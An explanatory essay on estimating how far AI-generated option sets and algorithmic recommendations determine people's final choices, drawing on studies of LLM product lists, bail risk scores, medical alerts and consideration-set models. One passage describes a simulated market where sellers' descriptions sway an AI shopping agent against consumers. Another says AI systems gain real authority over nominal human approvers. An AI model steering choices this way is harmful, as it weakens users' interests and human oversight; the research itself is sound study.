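# Measuring how far an AI-generated option set determines the human's final choice

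## What it means for an option set to decide a choice

An AI-generated option set is the group of alternatives that an AI system presents to a person, the chooser, who then makes a decision. It may be a ranked list of hotels, a shortlist of job applicants or a single recommended film. The official record usually shows only what the chooser picked. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have developed several ways to estimate how much the list determined that choice. All of them compare what people chose with what they would have chosen from a different list, or with no list at all. Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision afresh under both conditions, so every method needs some design or assumption to estimate the choice that wasn't observed.

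### Listing and choosing

Marketing researchers have described buying as a two-stage process since the 1960s (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*). A buyer first narrows everything on sale to a few alternatives worth weighing, called the consideration set, and then picks one. The set stays small because remembering and comparing alternatives takes effort.

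Software can take over much of the first stage. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) gives a formal model of this, in which a retailer offers a catalogue, an AI intermediary draws a smaller set from it, and the customer chooses from the smaller set. In one version the AI's ranking is partly a matter of chance. Each product carries a weight, a heavier product is more likely to take first place, the same rule fills second place from the products that remain, and the customer sees the top few. The chance that a customer ends up with a given product is then a sum over every list the AI might show:

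chance of buying i = Σ over lists L of (chance that the AI shows L) × (chance that the customer picks i from L)

If a customer considers only the products on the list, any list without product i adds zero to this sum, however much the customer would have liked the product. But real people ignore some listed options and sometimes consider unlisted ones, so researchers fit consideration-set models to work out which options they weighed.

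An AI can influence the final choice by leaving options out and by how it orders and describes the rest. Malthouse and colleagues documented omission by asking six large language models for up to five brands in each of five product categories. They repeated each request 40 times per model, which produced 1,200 lists. L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer never appeared among the hiking jackets, and Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared among the cordless drills. The models did have information about the missing brands. When the request described a particular shopper's needs, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When the request used the brands' own marketing language, which few shoppers would use, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%.

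Order matters even when omission doesn't affect the choice. Five drill brands appeared in every drill list, so a customer who kept to the list always had the same five to choose from, but DeWalt was usually at the top. Older research on shopping aids, cited by Malthouse and colleagues, found that people concentrate their attention near the top of a list.

An AI's description of a product can present it as one option among several or as a recommendation. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 product questions written by real users to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Among answers that named a product, ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") in 79%, Gemini in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT called a product "best" in 73% of these answers, Gemini in 43% and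 AI Overviews in 48%.

A language model composes its list when it receives a request, so a researcher can't inspect the options beforehand as they could a shop's shelf or a streaming service's catalogue. Malthouse and colleagues call the result a generated set, whose members and order can change when the same request is repeated. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) measured this variation by sending 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity, 50 times each from Germany and from the United States. They collected 60,000 responses within a few days in July 2026. Two answers to the same prompt listed different items first 32% of the time. In about four in ten of those cases, both lists contained both of the items that had been listed first, so only their order had changed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question three times, and for 27%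 to 40% of questions, depending on the system, the answers differed on whether any product deserved to be called the best.

These three studies describe only the listing stage. Nobody in them bought anything, so they don't show whether the lists changed what people bought. A list that leaves out half the market has no effect on a customer who already knows what to buy.

### Formal and real authority

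Economists studied the same problem in companies long before AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects, and at first neither knows how any of them would turn out. Each can put effort into finding out. The subordinate then reports on as many projects as he likes, and the boss picks one or none. A boss who has done her own research takes the project she prefers and so holds both kinds of authority. A boss who has done no research approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss could still overrule him.

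In this model, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to ignorance. The boss investigates more when she has more at stake, and less when she expects the subordinate to want what she wants. A boss with too many decisions to make investigates less, and so loses control of decisions that are formally hers.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, extends the argument to AI, claiming that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers keep final approval. Some of that authority belongs to the company that trained the system. Park compared an open-weight model before and after the training that vendors use to instil values, and found that the model was much less able to change its recommendation after this training, even when circumstances justified a change. Customers could not undo this with their own prompts. *Designing Human-AI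 Collaborative Science* (2026), on dividing research work between people and machines, adds that approval is more than a formality only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice.

*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) works out when an algorithm that can only advise can still steer a biased judge to the decisions its designer wants. The algorithm has less influence when the judge's aims are very different from the designer's. When it succeeds, the judge remains accountable for decisions that someone else in effect designed.

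Having real authority over a decision is different from changing it, though, and the share of decisions changed depends on the comparison. In Aghion and Tirole's model, suppose the boss manages to investigate one decision in five, the subordinate always knows the projects, and the two would favour the same project four times in five. The subordinate has real authority over 80% of decisions, but only 16% of all decisions (a fifth of that 80%) differ from what a fully informed boss would have chosen. Without the subordinate, a boss making the same effort would start no project when she knew nothing, so 80% of decisions differ from what she would have done alone.

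### The changed-choice share

Some notation makes the comparison explicit. Let S be the option set that the AI produced and S′ the baseline, meaning the arrangement to compare it with. The baseline might be no list, a random list, a list that a person drew up, or another algorithm's list. Write Y(S) for what a given chooser picks under S, and Y(S′) for what the same chooser would have picked in the same situation under S′. The changed-choice share is

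P(Y(S) ≠ Y(S′)),

the fraction of final choices that would have been different under the baseline.

People interpret a recommendation in light of what the system usually recommends, as *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) points out. For example, "hire this person" carries less weight from an algorithm that recommends everybody than from one that recommends a few. The S in Y(S) therefore has to stand for both the list and the system behind it, including whatever the chooser has learned about that system.

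An invented example shows why records of decisions are not enough. Two offices each fill 100 vacancies, with ten candidates for each. An AI lists three of the ten and marks one as best. A manager then hires whomever they like, on the list or off it.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired the marked candidate | 90 | 90 |
| Hired another candidate on the list | 8 | 8 |
| Hired a candidate off the list | 2 | 2 |
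| Would have made the same hire with no list | 85 | 30 |
| Changed-choice share against no list | 15% | 70% |

The offices' logs contain only the first three rows, which are identical for both offices. The override rate, the fraction of cases in which the chooser departs from the recommendation, is also 10% in both. The managers in office A mostly agree with the AI and would have found the same people without it, while those in office B mostly defer to it. Only the fourth row, which no log contains, distinguishes agreement from deference.

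The shares also depend on the baseline. For office A, the comparison with no list gave 15%. Compared with a random three of the ten candidates, the share would be about 70% or more, because a random list would leave out the person the office actually hired seven times in ten, and managers who kept to that list would have to hire someone else. For office B, a different baseline can lower the share. If a rival vendor's AI marks the same candidate in 95 of the 100 vacancies, and the managers follow its mark just as readily, switching vendors might change only five or six hires. Someone deciding whether to use any AI needs the 70%, while someone choosing between vendors needs the smaller figure, which doesn't show whether the managers are thinking for themselves.

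Running the same request twice on one system provides an informative baseline for comparing generated option sets. Based on figures from Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, a person who always chose the first item named would choose differently on the second run in roughly a third of cases. Researchers comparing two chatbots have to account for this variation before attributing any difference in choices to the chatbots.

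### What an experiment can pin down

Randomly showing half the choosers S and the other half S′ gives a reliable estimate of how often people pick each option under each set. It does not give the changed-choice share, because we observe each person's choice under only one set. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, illustrates this with a website test. If half the users click under each design, the new design may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker.

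What the experiment does supply is a range. Let p_j be the fraction choosing option j under S, and q_j the fraction choosing it under S′. Then

½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j| ≤ P(Y(S) ≠ Y(S′)) ≤ 1 − max(0, max_j (p_j + q_j − 1)).

Both ends of the range come from limits on how many people could make the same choice under both sets. The share who pick j both times cannot exceed the smaller of p_j and q_j. Adding up those smaller values gives the largest possible agreement, and subtracting that total from one gives the left-hand side. The other end depends on the smallest possible agreement. If 90% pick j under S and 80% under S′, the two groups add up to 170% of the population, so at least 70% must belong to both. Only one option can force such an overlap, since two would need more than 200% between them, so the formula takes a maximum rather than a sum. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment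 Effect*, prove a more general result that includes this one as a special case. They also show that the bounds are sharp, meaning that for each end of the range, some possible population reaches it and fits the data perfectly, so a larger sample removes sampling error but does not narrow the range.

The range can be very wide. Suppose 60% of people choose the first of two options under S and 40% choose it under S′. The changed-choice share could then be anywhere from 20% to 100%. At 20%, 20 of every 100 people switch from the first option to the second and the rest choose the same option under both sets. At 100%, the 60 who choose the first option under S would choose the second under S′, and the other 40 would do the opposite.

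Most people will find the story in which everybody reverses hard to believe, and *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) confirms, for outcomes with two values, that the ends of such ranges occur only under extreme conditions. Randomization alone cannot rule out those ends, but an assumption about people can. If S differs from S′ only in giving the first option a more prominent place, and if prominence never drives anyone away from an option, the share is exactly 20%. The counts from the two arms cannot show whether the assumption about prominence holds, and it may not, because some shoppers distrust whatever a site pushes at them.

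Knowing more about the choosers can also narrow the bounds. Kallus applies the bounds separately within groups that share observable characteristics and then averages them. Suppose half the choosers are regular customers, of whom 95% pick the first option under S and 75% under S′, and half are newcomers, of whom 25% and 5% do. The overall figures are still 60% and 40%, but the share of choices that change must lie between 20% and 30% in each group, and therefore overall. Separating the groups can also show that more choices changed than the totals imply. If regulars went from 90% to 10% while newcomers went from 30% to 70%, the totals would again be 60% and 40%, but at least 60% of choices would have changed.

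The two offices' employer could run the AI for every vacancy and show the managers its list for a random half. Suppose that when the list is hidden, managers hire the AI's marked candidate in 78% of vacancies in office A and 27% in office B. When the list is shown, both figures are 90%. The changed-choice share is then between 12% and 32% in office A, and between 63% and 83% in office B. These ranges contain the true values of 15% and 70%, and they do not overlap. The employer can therefore use the experiment to distinguish the two offices even though their logs are identical, but it gives only a range for each share.

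Having the same person choose from both sets would add information about the pairs of choices, but a manager who has already read one list cannot read the second as if they had never seen the first.

### Influence and harm

A high changed-choice share is not evidence that the choices got worse. The 70 hires that changed in office B may all have been improvements, and Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss does better by approving the proposal than by guessing. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which outcomes improved when workers had access to an algorithm's risk score. The workers used other information to target their investigations better on other dimensions, rather than simply following the score and targeting the children who scored higher.

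Judging harm requires measuring people's outcomes separately from their choices. Kallus groups people by whether their outcome would be better, worse or the same under one condition than under the other. An average can hide these differences, because the average effect is zero if a quarter of people are helped, a quarter are harmed and half are unaffected.

The changed-choice share is still useful here because it can limit the number of vacancies in which the list could have made the result worse. Suppose that in both offices 60% of hires would have stayed a year without the list and 70% do with it. Given only those percentages, the list could have worsened the result in anywhere from 0 to 30 of each office's 100 vacancies, and improved it in ten more than that. If the list affects the result only through who gets the job, a vacancy with the same hire has the same result. Office A has only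 15 vacancies with a different hire, so the improved and worsened vacancies must total no more than 15. Since they also differ by ten, at most two can have turned out worse. Office B has 70 changed hires, so its limit stays at 30.

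## Judges and risk scores: what override rates show

An override rate is the share of cases in which people depart from an algorithm's advice. Any organization that logs both the advice and the final decision can compute it, so it is often the first figure people quote about whether the human or the algorithm is in control. Much of the research on override rates comes from American courts, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person may go home before trial. Many judges now receive a risk score and a recommendation for each case, and they are free to ignore both.

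The override rate depends on what counts as a departure. If an AI lists several options and marks one as best, the chooser can reject the marked option or the whole list. In the two-office example, the rate was 10% for the marked option and 2% for the whole list. Under the first measure, a manager who picks the AI's second choice counts as independent, although the AI supplied that candidate too. When the system offers a single recommendation, as in bail, the two rates are the same.

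The overall override rate also depends on how often the algorithm makes each kind of recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, for an overall rate of 18%. The overall rate is low mainly because the algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases. If it had recommended detention in half of cases and the judges had overridden each kind of recommendation as often as before, the overall rate would have been 33%. A pretrial services officer could also advise the judge to disregard the algorithm, and did so in about 8% of cases. A judge who took that advice would count as overriding the algorithm, despite having deferred to the officer.

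### The Dane County trial

To tell whether judges followed a recommendation or already agreed with it, researchers need to know what the judges would have decided without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provided that comparison for the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on a person's age and criminal history. The assessment rates the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail, which the person must deposit to be released, or accept a signature bond, a promise to return to court.

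*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the assessment for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added more information. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. The first year of the trial produced 1,891 cases, counting only the first hearing for each person.

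Because staff calculated the assessment even when they withheld it, the researchers could check how often the judge agreed with a recommendation that the judge had never seen. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the counts from which these rates come:

| Recommendation | Judge disagreed, recommendation hidden | Judge disagreed, recommendation shown | Difference |
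|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | 3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) | 8.3 points |
| All cases | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) | 5.6 points |

The judge agreed with 75.5% of the recommendations that the printout showed, but also with 69.9% of the hidden ones, so the first figure alone overstates the judge's deference. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

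The two agreement rates are easy to confuse. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. In the trial's counts, that figure is 75.5%, and 70% is the agreement rate for cases in which judges were not shown a recommendation.

### Subtracting the agreement that would have happened anyway

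The way to correct raw agreement is to subtract the agreement rate when the recommendation is hidden from the rate when it is shown. In an invented example, managers pick the AI's candidate in 70% of cases when they see the recommendation and in 65% when they don't. The recommendation's effect is 5 percentage points, and treating the 70% as the effect would make it look 14 times as large.

The 5-point difference is only a lower limit on the share of choices that changed, because managers who move towards the AI's candidate cancel out those who move away from it.

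In Dane County, the judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, or 74.8% of cases with the recommendation hidden and 74.4% with it shown. Imai and colleagues accordingly found little overall effect on decisions. The totals were similar because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Showing the recommendation made a signature bond more likely where the formula favoured one, and made cash bail more likely where the formula favoured cash bail.

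Applying the previous section's bounds separately to the two kinds of recommendation and averaging the results gives a share of changed choices between about 5% and 51%, before allowing for sampling error. The lower figure is right if seeing a recommendation never led the judge to reject the recommended option when they would otherwise have chosen it. That assumption seems reasonable for a printout the judge could ignore.

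The judge saw the scores and criminal history along with the recommendation, so the 5-point difference measures the effect of the whole printout. The same judge also handled both groups of cases. If reading printouts in even-numbered cases led the judge to reason more like the formula in odd-numbered ones, where the printout was hidden, those cases were no longer a clean baseline and the difference understates the system's full influence. In the 2025 published version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues state that their method assumes no such spillover between cases. They limited the data to first arrests partly to make that assumption more believable.

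The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, in which judges again moved modestly towards the recommendations. The effect was larger among people with high risk scores. Of those who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. An average effect of 5 points across all cases can therefore hide an effect more than twice as large in one group.

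### Whether overrides improve decisions

The system's designers hoped judges would override bad advice, but a judge who overrides good advice makes things worse. These two kinds of override are hard to tell apart because courts never learn what a detained person would have done if released.

The Dane County trial avoids part of this problem. Because the trial randomly selected which cases came with a printout, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime if given a signature bond. If the judge gave signature bonds to fewer of those people in one group, more of them must have received cash bail unnecessarily. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4% of people in the group without a printout got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% in the group with one. Unnecessary cash bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage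 points lower with the printout, a difference well within what chance would produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in the judge's error rate, and no sign that the printout made the judge better at choosing which recommendations to override.

Angelova and colleagues studied overrides in 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges responded to the algorithm. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's recommendation switched from release to detain. People just above and just below that cutoff are much alike, so the drop estimates the advice's effect on borderline cases without a randomized trial. But the summary risk score the judges saw also rose from 5 to 6 at the cutoff, so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

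To measure the quality of the overrides, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, for example, the algorithm would release the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people will still release the lowest-scoring people first, so the two misconduct rates will match. The rates differ only if the judge ranks people differently, and the better ranking produces the lower rate.

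The difficulty is that the algorithm's 85% includes some people the judge detained. To address this, the researchers relied on the court's near-random assignment of judges to cases. In an invented example, among people below a given score, the share of those released who miss court or get rearrested is 14% for judges who release 80% of the group, 16% for judges who release 90%, and 17% for judges who release 95%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18% for the whole group.

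By this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. These shares depend on the extrapolation. When the researchers instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained person, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to show reliably which ones beat the algorithm.

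The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. A court could therefore have learned almost nothing from override rates about which judges were most skilled.

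An algorithm can rank people well by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them, so these results need not conflict with those from Dane County. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the judges and the algorithm ranked people. The Dane County comparison used the formula's own cutoff, which was harsher than the judge's, and found that following the formula in every case would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did.

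Differences in leniency also complicate comparisons between judges. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed them most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, with no difference in reoffending. This is good evidence that the stricter judges' extra detentions did little to improve safety. It is weaker evidence that the recommendations influenced judges, because the decisions of a judge who releases nearly everyone will match nearly every recommendation to release, even if the judge never reads them.

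### How adherence changes over time

A judge's response to an algorithm can also change over time, so an override rate applies to the period in which it was measured. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million criminal cases there, found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released. Both changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Citing Stevenson's work, The Intercept (2020) reported that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

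Kentucky's judges overrode the advice far more often than Dane County's did. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge released 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without monetary bail, overriding the default in almost two-thirds of these cases. The share of these defendants released before trial rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Still, the early 13-point rise in releases without bail shows that advice can change a sizeable number of decisions even where judges often override it.

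Judges in other courts have changed their behaviour too. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores lengthened felony sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before the vote, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

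The election result suggests that judges sometimes follow a recommendation because ignoring it has become risky for them. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice faces more blame if that person commits a crime. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides evidence for this from a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?*, McKay's (2025) account of the research, explains that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a particular decision, for instance by reducing the blame if a lenient decision turns out badly. If so, a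 court could change its override rate by changing who gets blamed for mistakes, without altering the algorithm.

### Advice known to be wrong

When the advice is good, a person who defers to it and a person who checks it carefully will often make the same choice. Their choices differ when the advice is wrong, so researchers can tell them apart by waiting for a system to fail or by planting errors.

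A failure of the first kind occurred in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A tool shows them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some wrong inputs, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have produced. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them grounds to doubt a score that didn't fit.

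This is stronger evidence of independent judgment than an override rate, because it shows that the overrides were concentrated where they were needed. However, the errors came from an accident rather than random assignment, so the families whose scores were wrong may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the workers' decisions.

A randomized trial removes that doubt. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received correct advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice for three of the six cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI and were free to disregard the advice. Those given correct advice scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed advice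 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases averaged about 28 points.

The first group received correct advice, so a doctor in the second group could have lost marks either by believing an error or by missing the help the first group had. Separating these effects would require a third group working without AI. Even so, the doctors given wrong advice scored much lower, while the Allegheny workers partly corrected for wrong scores. One likely reason is that a language model supplies an argument with its answer, and a wrong diagnosis with plausible reasoning is harder to spot than a number that doesn't match the file. The Allegheny workers also had their own records to check the score against.

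### Overrides of advice that is not worth following

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous. In a research review, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these drug safety alerts. Many alerts concern risks that the doctor has already considered or that don't apply to the patient, and doctors who see dozens a day learn to click past them, so the high override rates don't prove that doctors are unusually strong-minded.

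Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, checked whether such overrides were justified. Doctors overrode 78% of alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys and 77% of alerts about allergies. But reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. Out of every 100 alerts of each kind, doctors inappropriately overrode about 6 allergy alerts and 69 kidney alerts.

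Alerts also make influence unusually easy to measure, because a doctor sees one only after entering a prescription, so the software has already recorded what she would have done without it. If the doctors who did not override the kidney alerts changed their prescriptions, the alerts changed about 22% of those decisions. In Dane County, where the judge overrode fewer than a quarter of the recommendations, showing the recommendations may have changed only about 5% of decisions. The alerts could therefore have had about four times as much effect despite being overridden far more often, because most of the agreement in Dane County would have occurred anyway.

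### Overriding half of an AI's recommendations

Frequent overriding may still leave people exposed to a system that works against them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) explores this by simulating an online market. Six sellers offer products of different quality, a platform ranks them, and an AI shopping agent picks one for the customer. The agent has biases modelled on those of real language models, above all a strong preference for products near the top of the page. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform learns to sell the top places to the highest bidders, and the sellers learn to write descriptions that sway the agent. When both learn, consumer surplus (a product's quality minus its price) is 37.1% lower than in a market where the platform ranks by quality and nobody manipulates anything.

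Affonso then let customers ignore the agent with a fixed probability and buy the highest-quality product instead. The harm fell to 33.7% when they did so 10% of the time and to 29.7% at 20%. It was still 15.1% when customers overrode half of the agent's recommendations.

The model behind these figures optimistically assumes that customers find the best product, without effort or error, whenever they ignore the agent. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, made things worse with their overrides. But the model also assumes that customers override at random. Real customers might override mainly when a recommendation looks suspicious, as the Allegheny workers did with faulty scores, and so avoid more harm with fewer overrides.

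The 50% counts how often customers choose for themselves, whatever they end up buying, so it also differs slightly from an override rate in the sense used for judges. Sometimes the agent would have picked the highest-quality product too. A log of recommendations and purchases would record those cases as agreement, so an override rate computed from it would be below 50%.

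## Students choosing from hidden menus: a consideration-set model put to the test

An override rate doesn't show whether the people who followed a recommendation looked at anything else. A shopper who buys the first of 30 listed products may have compared ten of them or only one. This matters for judging the list's influence, because a shopper who compared ten might well have bought the same product if the list had been in a different order. Consideration-set models use patterns in people's purchases to estimate which options they considered.

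### Why the set matters so much

*Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models* (Hauser, 1978) introduced a way to measure how much a model reduces uncertainty about people's choices. Suppose a customer is equally likely to buy any of 100 brands. Learning which three she is considering removes about 76% of the uncertainty, even if she then picks among the three at random. In real data, according to *Consider or Choose?* (Akchen and Mitrofanov, 2023), Hauser's model with consideration sets explained up to 78% of the variation in customers' choices, while a standard model based on preferences alone explained about a quarter.

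Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, reported that buyers considered an average of 3.9 brands of deodorant, 4.0 of coffee and 3.3 of frozen dinners. In their model, a buyer stops adding brands when the likely gain from one more no longer justifies the effort.

Akchen and Mitrofanov studied an extreme version of the idea, in which customers have no favourites within the set and pick from it at random. In grocery sales data, this model predicted purchases about as well as much more elaborate ones. But people leave out brands they already know they dislike, so the set partly reflects their own taste, and the result doesn't mean that whoever fills the set controls the purchase.

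Manski gave the idea a general mathematical form in 1977, which Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, take as their starting point. Let s_j be option j's observed share of choices, π_C the chance that a person considers exactly the set C, and r_j(C) the chance that they pick j from that set. Then

s_j = Σ_C π_C · r_j(C),

where the sum runs over every set that contains j. The formula has the same form as the one for an AI intermediary that shows customers a list, but a shop can record its lists, while a consideration set exists only in the customer's head.

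Purchase data alone therefore have more than one possible explanation. If a drill has 20% of sales, perhaps everyone considers it and one in five likes it best, or perhaps only 40% consider it and half of those like it best. In the first case, an AI that drew everyone's attention to the drill would change nothing. In the second, it would change 30% of all choices and raise the drill's share to 50%, provided that the people who had overlooked the drill have the same tastes as those who hadn't.

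Researchers used to settle such questions by surveying customers, tracking their eyes, or assuming that something like advertising affects whether people notice a product but not how much they like it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl think such assumptions are often doubtful, because an advertisement may also persuade. They instead look for evidence of inattention in how people respond to prices.

### What prices can show about attention

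Suppose that everyone compares every insurance plan and buys the one worth most to them after subtracting its price. If plan A becomes a dollar dearer, the people who move from A to B are those who had preferred A to B by less than a dollar. If B becomes a dollar dearer instead, the people who move from B to A had preferred B by less than a dollar. For small price changes, both groups consist of people who were almost indifferent between the two plans, so the groups are the same size. In symbols,

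∂s_B/∂p_A = ∂s_A/∂p_B,

where the left side is the rate at which B's share grows as A's price rises, and the right side is the reverse.

The equality can fail if a price change also affects who is paying attention. In the simplest case, each customer has a default, such as last year's plan. Some customers are "asleep" and keep the default without looking at anything else. The rest are awake and compare all the plans. The fraction awake, μ, depends on the default's price p0, because a steep increase makes people look around. Writing r_0 and r_j for the shares that the default and plan j get among people who are awake, the observed shares are

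s_0 = (1 − μ) + μ·r_0

s_j = μ·r_j.

A higher default price sends customers to plan j in two ways. Some people who were already comparing plans now prefer j, and some who were asleep wake up and choose it:

∂s_j/∂p0 = μ·∂r_j/∂p0 + r_j·∂μ/∂p0.

A higher price for plan j affects only people who are awake, since nobody else knows about it:

∂s_0/∂p_j = μ·∂r_0/∂p_j.

Among people who are awake, the two price responses are equal, so subtracting the second line from the first leaves only r_j·∂μ/∂p0, the newly awake customers who choose j. Replacing r_j with s_j/μ and rearranging gives

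∂log μ/∂p0 = (1/s_j)(∂s_j/∂p0 − ∂s_0/∂p_j).

Every term on the right side of the formula is observable in a market with enough price variation. Suppose plan j has a share of 0.2. Its share grows by 0.006 for each dollar added to the default's price, while the default's share grows by 0.004 for each dollar added to j's price. The formula gives (1/0.2)(0.006 − 0.004) = 0.01, so each dollar added to the default's price increases the number of people comparing plans by about 1%.

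That is a proportional change, so it is the same whether the share of people awake rises from 50% to 50.5% or from 25% to 25.25%. To find the share itself, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would wake up if the default became expensive enough. They can then work backwards from 100%, adding up the proportional changes. If the rate stayed at 0.01 per dollar and everyone was awake after a $100 increase, about 37% of customers would be awake today. If it took a $200 increase to wake everyone, about 14% would be awake today.

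No insurer charges prices high enough to show the point at which every customer pays attention, so in practice researchers also assume that attention follows a particular S-shaped curve. Data at two default prices are then enough to determine the whole curve, but the estimated level of attention depends on the assumed shape as well as on the data.

The method can also handle customers who are paying attention but look at only some of the options. Each option has its own probability φ of being considered, which depends on its own price and not on which other options are available. A person therefore considers options 1 and 2 but not 3 with probability φ_1·φ_2·(1 − φ_3). Ten options make 45 pairs, and each pair can have its own asymmetry. The model has only about ten attention responses to explain all 45, so researchers can check whether the asymmetries follow the predicted pattern.

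### The student experiment

Consideration-set models are hard to check because nobody can usually see which options a person considered. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested one in an experiment where they knew which options each student had. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. For each choice, a computer drew a random selection from ten goods and gave each a random price. At the end, it picked one of the 50 choices, and the student received the item they had chosen in it and the rest of the $25 in cash, so they had a reason to choose carefully each time.

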